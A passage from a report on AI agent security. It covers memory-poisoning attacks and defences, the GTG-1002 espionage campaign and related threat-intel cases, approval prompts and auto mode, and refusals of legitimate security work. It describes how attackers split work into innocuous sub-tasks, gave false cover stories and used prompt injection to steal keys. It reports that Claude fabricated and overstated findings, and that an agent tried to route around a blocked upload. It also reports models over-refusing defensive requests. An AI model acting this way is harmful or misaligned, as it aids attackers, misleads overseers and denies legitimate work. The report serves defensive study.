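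### Fading and copying

In the longest sequences, which had up to 60 sessions, Yang and colleagues found that attacks on four of the five memory systems succeeded less often as time passed. The success rate against the fifth, Letta, stayed at about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack, probably because Letta keeps a block of core memory permanently in the prompt.

A fuller memory also weakens an attack. When the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory, agents retrieved the planted memory less often with every system. With Letta, retrieval fell from 56% of later tasks to 8%, and no later attack succeeded. But with Memora, at least one attack succeeded in 45% of runs, so an organisation can't rely on ordinary use to make a planted memory harmless.

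An agent that obeys a planted memory may copy it by saving a record of what it did, and that record can later look like a precedent. Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content in the untailored runs retrieved at least one such copy. Deleting the original memory would have left those copies in place.

### Screening memories before the agent saves them

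Ordinary prompt injection filters look for commands, but a planted memory can be a plain statement that a supplier has changed banks. The best of four filters that Dash and colleagues tested caught 68% of memory attacks and flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable instructions but only 43% of the rest. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports a filter that caught 83% of prompt injections but none of 360 poisoned memories.

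Developers can also warn the model not to save memories when instructed to by outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues used automated tuning to improve such a warning, which cut the storage of false preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 1.2% on GPT-5.5, and from 95.0% to 6.2% on Kimi K2.6. When they adapted the attack to the warning, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%. The warning didn't stop users from saving memories on purpose.

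A stricter approach is to make every new memory pass a separate judge. Torres and colleagues built a defence of this kind, AM-Sentry, with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model scores each memory from 0 to 1 on four qualities, and ordinary code calculates

$$\text{usefulness} = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad \text{danger} = t(1 - o)$$

Here $u$ is the memory's likely future use, $r$ its reliability, $t$ how much it acts as an instruction and $o$ how trustworthy its origin is. The agent saves the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and danger is below 0.6. But the scoring guide sets $t$ at 0 for a fact and 0.1 for a contact detail, so a false email address can never count as dangerous, whoever sent it. This may partly explain why the middle level still admitted at least 70% of planted memories with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

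At the strictest level, one model answers seven questions about a memory, including whether it could do harm and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then checks whether the text has manipulated the first. This level admitted 15% of planted memories on average with three of the models, but 77% with a small Llama model that struggled with the format. Adding a second screen at retrieval reduced the overall attack success rate to below 12%, or 20% with Llama.

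AM-Sentry made the agents only slightly less useful in a simulated working week. Agents using the A-MEM memory system chose the right tools about as often as before, and their answers scored at most 0.04 lower on a 0-to-1 measure of how closely they matched the correct ones. However, Torres and colleagues didn't test AM-Sentry against attackers who knew about it, and such knowledge can matter a lot, as the example of Kimi K2.6 shows.

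### Memories that are harmful only together

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against three kinds of attack, using 1,227 cases and ten models. The first kind planted a single harmful memory. The second split the harmful content across several memories that each looked plausible, much as a decomposition attack splits a task. The third planted a memory that stayed dormant until a particular job came up, such as the month-end report. The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's answer, and how often it answered correctly without an attack.

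| Defence | All attacks | Single | Split | Dormant | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Filter out unusual memories | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Check consistency before saving | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| All three | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

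The check before saving worked best against single planted memories and less well when the harm appeared only later. Favouring reliable sources did little against single memories but stopped most attacks split across several memories, because these often fail if the agent retrieves only some of the pieces. Using both defences worked much better than using either alone, and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point.

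Gao and colleagues also removed the planted memories from the retrieved text and reran the same requests. This corrected between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers, depending on the kind of attack. Removal at retrieval therefore works well when the defender knows which memories to remove, but identifying them is hard. *SMSR* (2026) proves that a fixed filter that checks only a memory's content and the current request can't guarantee protection, because an attacker with unlimited resources can always find a harmful memory that the filter accepts. The proof concerns the worst case, so such filters can still stop many attacks, but the result supports recording each memory's source when the agent writes it.

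### Labels that follow a memory

A memory can easily lose the label that records its origin. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent rewrites a web page in its own words and saves the result, which then looks like the agent's own knowledge. The label therefore has to be carried over every time memories are summarised or merged. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) has the platform keep the labels and adds a check before the agent acts on a memory.

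Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of labelling an agent's memories by source. Six recent models each worked through 60 sessions of simulated office work, repeated with variations so that each model faced 150 planted items. In one version, the agent could see whether each memory came from the user or from outside. In another, software also enforced the labels by preventing an outside memory from leading to a payment or data transfer until the user had confirmed it.

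| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed without asking the user, no defence | The same, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
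| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 86% |

The last two columns come from runs without any attack. Every model ended at 86% because facts such as a genuine supplier's new bank account also arrive from outside, and the user had to confirm each one once. The agent then treated it as the user's own statement.

Showing labels without enforcing them sometimes led models to ask users more questions than enforcing them did. With labels only shown, Sonnet 5.5 completed just 75% of requests without asking, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 70%. The memory system had merged the users' statements with outside information and given the result the lower level of trust, so these cautious models asked again for things the user had already told them. The enforced version kept users' statements separate from outside information.

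Haiku 5.5 looks very safe without a defence, partly because it saves so little. It saved only three of eight genuine bank accounts that arrived in documents. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better than these figures suggest.

Labels can do harm if the system uses them to decide what an agent can read. In *Utility Under Attack*, ranking memories by trust pushed out every outside memory that contained the needed evidence, and the agent answered only about 4% of 120 questions correctly. Motwani's rules avoid this by letting the agent read outside memories but limiting what those memories can make it do.

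### Expiry and repair

Expiry limits how long a planted memory can work, but it also removes true information. In Motwani's labelled versions, outside memories expired after 20 sessions. With labels enforced, the agent failed to find a genuine detail in 1% to 7% of requests, because the detail had expired or the model had never saved it. In the earlier illustration, a 20-session limit would lower the attacker's chance only from 84% to 71%. The limit also has to apply to notes the agent derives from the original text. When Motwani applied expiry only to the exact text returned by tools, it made no difference, because the agent's own notes remained.

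*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tries to make expiry selective by gradually reducing the weight of suspicious memories. In its experiment, the weight of planted memories fell almost to zero within a few rounds, while harmless ones kept nearly their full weight. This depends on the system telling the two kinds apart, and they overlapped substantially on one of the signals it used.

Once someone notices an attack, they can ask the agent to repair its memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 310 cases with 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. In one case, a document contains a payment procedure that applies only until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the date and could follow it in July, sending money to an obsolete account. Across all cases, the hostile content stayed in memory 84.2% of the time and led to its intended harm 50.3%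 of the time. When asked to clean up, the agents removed the hostile content and kept all the required harmless memories in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases.

*memorywire* (2026) scores repairs with a formula that gives no credit for either doing nothing or wiping the whole store:

$$\text{score} = \text{harmonic mean}(\text{poison removed}, \text{useful memory kept}) \times \text{resistance to its return}$$

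A tool that searched memories for suspicious content scored 0.036 out of 1. Checking where memories came from and restoring an earlier version worked better. The hardest cases were false instructions inside otherwise genuine memories, because every automatic method that removed the instruction also destroyed the true information stored with it. The memorywire tool sets these memories aside for a person to review.

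Repair must also cover anything the agent made from the false memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that hostile content can survive in summaries, search indexes and copies after an apparent clean-up. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds rules, saved plans and skills. If the procurement agent has skipped a supplier's checks because of a false note, staff would need to delete the note, any record that presents the skipped checks as normal, and any procedure based on either.

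### Companies that plant memories

The best field evidence concerns advertising rather than theft. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different attempts to plant promotional memories, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Many websites now have a button that offers to summarise a page with AI. These companies' buttons opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

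Every case involved a real business, and one was a security vendor. Free tools let any website add such a button, and their marketing presents it as a way to appear in more AI answers. Several attempts promoted sources of health or financial advice, so the harm could be more than commercial.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not count how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The findings therefore show that ordinary companies think the method is worth trying, but they do not show how many people now get biased recommendations.

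Origin labels can also fail against these links, because the hostile instruction arrives in the user's own message. A system that trusts everything in that message would label the false memory as the user's statement. Motwani assumed in the experiment that attackers could not reach this channel. An assistant could prevent the mislabelling by treating text supplied by a link as outside content until the user confirms it.

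Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. But many people won't do this regularly, and a note that praises a real company is easy to overlook. Asking users about a few important memories when they matter is more practical. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint to hold any new memory that contradicts an old one until the user confirms it.

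Even this depends on the user's attention. In Motwani's enforced version, every attack that still succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick succeeded because the simulated user approved a false value. When the user approved half of the false values, the success rate of attacks on Llama rose from 5% to 15%. It stayed at zero for Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Haiku 5.5, because these models asked the user for the correct detail instead of proposing the planted one. For a payment, an agent should therefore ask the employee for the supplier's account number, or look it up in the company's records, rather than show a remembered number and ask whether it is right.

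## How have real attackers used these capabilities?

Experiments can show that an attack works, but evidence on whether spies and criminals use it comes mainly from threat reports, in which AI developers and security companies describe attackers they have caught. Most of the cases are misuse, in which attackers run their own agents. By late 2026, some attackers were leaving nearly all the technical work to their agents.

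### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

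The group had built a framework around Claude Code that ran each attack roughly as follows:

1. A person chose a target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses, often working on several targets at once.
3. Claude tested whether it could exploit a weakness and wrote up its findings. A person then decided whether to go ahead.
4. Claude broke in, collected credentials and worked out which systems they opened. A person had to approve access to particularly sensitive ones.
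5. Claude searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. A person made the final decision about what to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting one weakness, with two to ten minutes of work by a person. It spent two to six hours extracting a database, with 5 to 20 minutes of work by a person. If people's shorter times match Claude's shorter times, people did only about 3% to 5% of the work in these two examples, measured by time. Anthropic's overall estimate for people is higher, at 10% to 20% of the effort, perhaps because it includes setting up each campaign.

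The framework used Claude as an orchestrator that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as checking whether a credential worked, and gave them to sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the sub-agents had no information about the wider attack. DecompBench later measured this weakness in controlled tests. The attackers also falsely claimed to work for genuine cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences, which provided an innocent explanation for a long series of security tasks.

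The group wrote little malware of its own and relied mostly on open-source programs that security testers commonly use. It connected them to Claude through MCP servers, so most of its engineering went into making existing programs work together.

Claude also kept structured notes on the systems it had discovered, the credentials and data it had collected, and the progress of each attack. The notes let a campaign resume after an interruption, even days later, without anyone having to reconstruct what had happened, and made it easy for one operator to take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group gave other teams its access to some victims once it had the intelligence it wanted.

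### Invented results and detection

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Some credentials it reported obtaining didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers therefore had to check all its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

That obstacle may be smaller than it sounds. An attacker can check a stolen password by trying to log in, which is much easier than checking an agent's summary of a contract. Later attackers also automated the checking. One group in Anthropic's September 2026 report retested each finding before adding it to its records, and another tested its attacks on its own copies of the target software.

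The deception lasted long enough for the group to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the framework sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

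Speed alone would be a poor sign of an attack, though, since the thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem must also have sent requests faster than any person could. A monitor has to combine speed with evidence of what the agents are doing and to whom.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Some outside security researchers were sceptical of the report when it came out. They complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders look for the same attacker. They also questioned whether Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic said, and how new the attack was, given that it used familiar tools.

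The first complaint is fair because the report names no victims and gives no technical traces, so outsiders can't check its account. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators for several of its cases.

The 80% to 90% estimate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. These are good evidence that software was driving the attack, but they don't show how long people spent building that software or checking Claude's results elsewhere. The objection that the group used familiar tools is weaker, because Anthropic said the novelty was in how the group combined them.

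### How Anthropic scored 832 banned accounts

To see how attackers use AI beyond a single campaign, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics (goals such as gaining access or stealing data) and techniques (ways of achieving them). This produced 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics.

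They also gave each account the risk score mentioned earlier, which adds up components for threat profile, the model's contribution and impact. The score runs from 0 to 100 and corresponds to a low, medium, high or critical tier. It is based on Anthropic's classifiers and on threat intelligence from inside and outside the company.

A traditional risk equation multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues add the components instead, because they want to decide which users deserve attention. For example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally create an attack program that can spread by itself. Multiplying would give a score of zero, because the user means no harm. If, for illustration, each component can contribute up to a third of a 100-point total, and this user gets nothing for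 threat profile but 90% of the maximum for the other two, the sum is 60. A high score therefore means that a case is worrying, not that an attack is likely to succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. With this many accounts, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may have contributed. The sample also includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so if investigators became better at documenting serious cases, the share would rise even if attackers had not changed.

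Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. For example, 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one system to another inside a victim's network. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, and no other technique was as strong a sign of high risk. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because it gives this technique a high weight.

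Other signs that investigators often use were less informative. Risk correlated only weakly with an attacker's technical skill (0.28, after the researchers removed skill from the risk score) and with the number of techniques used (0.27). Using a coding agent didn't indicate high risk either, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

### Orchestration has no entry in ATT&CK

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable set, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out for its scaffolding, which let Claude carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next.

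ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, had no category for using agents to carry out an attack. If one team used 30 techniques by hand over three months and another used agents to carry out the same 30 in three days, ATT&CK would describe both attacks identically, although the second team could attack many more victims in the same time.

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the catalogue's entry for the GTG-1002 operation, lists about two dozen techniques, including obtaining access to AI and using it to generate content. According to its summary, the attackers split the work into separate tasks for agents, but none of the listed techniques covers this orchestration. The entry relies on Anthropic's account, so it does not independently confirm the campaign.

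The gap matters because security teams use ATT&CK's categories to compare attacks and decide what to detect. A company could have a good detector for every technique on GTG-1002's list and still not notice that one automated system was using them in sequence. Guru and colleagues want new categories for behaviour that connects techniques, such as autonomous decisions about where to go next. Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE and, in the meantime, developing its own signals for attacks that run through many steps or use tools connected by MCP.

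### From one spy agency to students and lone activists

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concluded that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state espionage groups to individuals. Some attackers had built their own frameworks, while others had downloaded public ones that provide much of the same scaffolding.

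One group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organisations and used all three capabilities:

- A lead agent split up the work of exploring and exploiting networks and gave the pieces to many sub-agents working in parallel.
- Tools for analysing software let agents look for unknown flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible discoveries in a month.
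- A persistent memory kept target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions, so each session could start where the last had stopped.

The group stole student data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also had 13 agents that collected public material on a schedule without supervision.

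A lone French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist pursued 42 organisations, got into at least 14, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, and the activist mixed the requests in with those of the keys' legitimate owners.

A third case combined hijacking with misuse. GTG-50020, a financially motivated Russian-speaking attacker, used prompt injection to make an AI company's automated testing system hand over the API keys it held. The attacker then used the keys to continue attacking that company and others. In a follow-up campaign, the attacker tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Defences against prompt injection therefore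 protect other people as well as the agent's owner, because attackers can use what they take from a hijacked agent to attack others.

These cases also make it harder to identify attackers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators have long treated sophisticated operations as a sign of state involvement. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign of this.

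People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious intrusions a person directed every step, so an attack can do serious harm even when the AI has little autonomy. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. These cases show that students and lone activists can now run this kind of campaign, but not that most attackers do.

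Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to help with attacks. This is encouraging, but Fable was available for only about the last three months of the period, and attackers may have preferred models that interrupted them less.

### What Google, OpenAI and Microsoft found

Google's reports are a useful comparison because they also draw on Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which investigates break-ins for victims. Google can therefore find attacks that never involved its Gemini models.

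In February 2026, Google reported that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agents, and that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence operations achieve a breakthrough with AI. By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected Chinese group that had used agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group stored what it knew about the targets' systems in Graphiti, one of the memory systems tested in MemoryDojo, so that the agent could decide which tool to use next. It also used a multi-agent framework to find and confirm weaknesses. These methods closely resemble GTG-1002's, and Google found them independently.

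In September, Google described criminals who used a coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. In late October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised organisations on defending against intruders who use agent frameworks built for penetration testing.

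In November, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system of several agents that watched for security updates to widely used software. When an update appeared, the system worked out which flaw it fixed, wrote an attack and used it against organisations that had not yet installed the update. The victims' data suggested that they were French media, entertainment and education websites. A person had to set up the system but, unlike GTG-1002's operators, did not have to approve each stage.

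Google inferred from comments in the attackers' code that they spoke Russian, but it did not name a group. It also found public attack frameworks in use against an American aerospace organisation and targets in Asia. Arghire (2026) adds in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that state-backed groups and criminals are increasingly using AI across their operations.

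Some of Google's other figures are harder to interpret. It counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026. AI probably contributed to the increase, but the count doesn't show how many AI found. When vendors fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most didn't work.

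OpenAI's reports are less dramatic. In October 2025, a month before Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported no evidence of new tactics, or that OpenAI's models had given attackers novel offensive abilities. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, are mostly scams and covert influence operations. These reports don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's findings, since attackers may have preferred Claude Code for campaigns like GTG-1002, or the companies may have looked for different things.

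OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that an attacker may use several AI models at different points in an operation. If so, each company's report may describe only part of an attack.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi in order to infect guests' devices. Anthropic says the group's AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and automatically rebuilt any that was detected. Microsoft had described the same hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. This outside evidence supports Anthropic's account of the attack, though not necessarily its account of how much AI did.

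### Only the attackers who get caught

All these reports cover only attackers who were detected. If 100 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use a service, and its provider catches 80% of the careless and 10% of the careful, its records will contain 80 careless attackers and 10 careful ones. Careless attackers will therefore look eight times as common as careful ones. GTG-1002 was noticeable because it worked fast and for a sustained period. A group that spread the same work over several months and many accounts might not appear in any report.

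The companies also have an interest in how readers interpret their findings. Anthropic argues that the abilities attackers misuse make Claude crucial for defence, and Google sells incident response. But they also have reason to play down attacks, since reporting a serious one means admitting that their safeguards failed to prevent it.

We therefore can't tell from the reports how common these attacks are, or what share of all cybercrime involves agents. Even the rise from 33% to 56% covers only a selection of the accounts that one company caught. But the reports are good evidence that such attacks happen, particularly since Anthropic and Google found similar methods through different sources. Researchers could learn more about how common the attacks are by examining a random sample of break-ins from the victims' side for signs of agents.

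### Where to intervene

Screening requests one at a time would not have stopped GTG-1002, because each request looked legitimate on its own and came with a plausible cover story. Checking that story might have helped, for example through verified access for security professionals. A provider could also try to block the development of attack tools, the stage at which most of the banned accounts used Claude, but many honest programmers and security testers write similar code.

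The most promising point for a provider to intervene is when an agent moves from preparing an attack to acting inside somebody else's network. Few of the banned accounts reached this stage, and those that did were among the riskiest. GTG-1002's operators considered this step important enough to require human approval. A provider could similarly hold the agent's next action until it has checked who authorised the work. The first check would have to be automatic, because Claude could extract a database within hours.

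The system that Google reported in November combined leading commercial models with others that ran on the attackers' own hardware, so even a very good monitor at one provider would miss part of the activity. Customers can make it harder for attackers to hide behind stolen API keys by keeping their keys out of public code.

Potential victims can defend themselves whichever model an attacker uses. Anthropic says none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. They relied on familiar methods such as phishing, stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched software. So stronger logins and faster updates still help, although GTG-10007's discoveries show that updates can't cover every flaw.

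The agents' speed can also help defenders. Google found that automated attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. In GTG-1002's attacks, Claude stole credentials and systematically tried them on one system after another. An agent that does this will probably try a decoy credential too, which would set off an alarm on the victim's network even if no AI provider can see the attack.

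## Who pays for the defences?

Decoys and faster updates mostly burden attackers, but other defences take time or abilities away from honest people. Programmers have to approve their agents' commands, and security professionals are refused help with legitimate work. How much attackers lose depends on how easily they can switch to another model.

### Approving without reading

Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they seem to review plans more carefully than single commands.

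Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study to find out whether people notice a bad command. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never have run. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But many real users have turned the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and by June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

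Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a user spends five seconds on each prompt. If users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, they would have to answer about 74,000 prompts, or roughly 100 hours' worth, to stop one.

Independent studies also suggest that approval prompts get little attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because heavy users encounter more of both. The respondents were volunteers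 describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Policies that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or letting a model decide. Most overreaching actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

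### Automatic approval and sandboxes

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of Claude Code's permission prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts return.

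The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Using both together would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

A classifier that blocked every command would score 100% on this test, so interpreting the result requires a false-positive rate. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one block, but this figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistakes. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

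Auto mode moves much of the burden from the user to the provider. The classifier uses extra tokens on every call, and Anthropic has stopped charging individual and team subscribers for them. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may do this better than the testers did if they see one such request a week instead of fifty in a session.

A sandbox can also reduce the need for prompts by limiting the damage a bad command can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new capability. A large company can pay an administrator to do this once for everyone, but a freelancer has to do it alone.

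These options fit what developers say they want. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Salerno and colleagues add that a user should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent refused one command may try another with the same effect. In one case inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it.

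Prompts are therefore a burden that honest users could mostly do without. The tasks that fail under CaMeL and the false alarms from a misuse monitor are harder to call unnecessary, because those defences stop attacks that users are unlikely to notice.

### Refusing the defenders

Security professionals bear a different burden because their ordinary work resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often language models refused legitimate defensive requests. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off ways into a computer), 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded ones, even when the purpose was defensive.

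Models refused more often when users explained that they were defenders or had permission for the work, perhaps because attackers such as GTG-1002's operators make the same claims. A model can't check these claims from the conversation, so training it to be more trusting would also help impostors.

These measurements date from March 2026 or earlier, and AI developers have since changed their models and safeguards. However, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's generally available models still "block most cyber work". Anyone can use those models to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts, but someone who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable may have to be verified first.

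### Access for people who can prove who they are

Verified access began with small groups. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it added about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it merged Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program.

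OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By April it was trying to make its tools more widely available than Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The programme is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak, which has two tiers, Blue and Red.

| Access | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
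| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations only, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Organisations only, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |
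| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations, governments and adults applying alone |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised security tests, vulnerability research | Businesses, with a few individuals admitted as exceptions |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval |

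Approved users face fewer safeguards, but some remain. Anthropic bans extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, and warns that approved users may still have legitimate requests blocked. OpenAI allows work only on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers.

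Independent penetration testers are the clearest losers. They can join Anthropic's Defense tier as individuals, but that tier doesn't cover penetration testing. To apply for the Red Team tier, they need a business with a recognised accreditation or similar proof, such as recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without such proof, the business must be at least a year old, employ at least two testers with suitable certificates, run background checks and control its staff's devices. Once approved, it needs separate approval to work for clients.

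A competent tester who has just started a one-person business may therefore fail to qualify, while a large bank can submit certificates it already has. The target for a Red Team decision is two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. The target for Defense applications is two days.

OpenAI's programme is no longer clearly the more open of the two. An individual in Anthropic's Defense tier can use Mythos 5.2 with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Daybreak Blue users, and an individual normally can't apply for Red.

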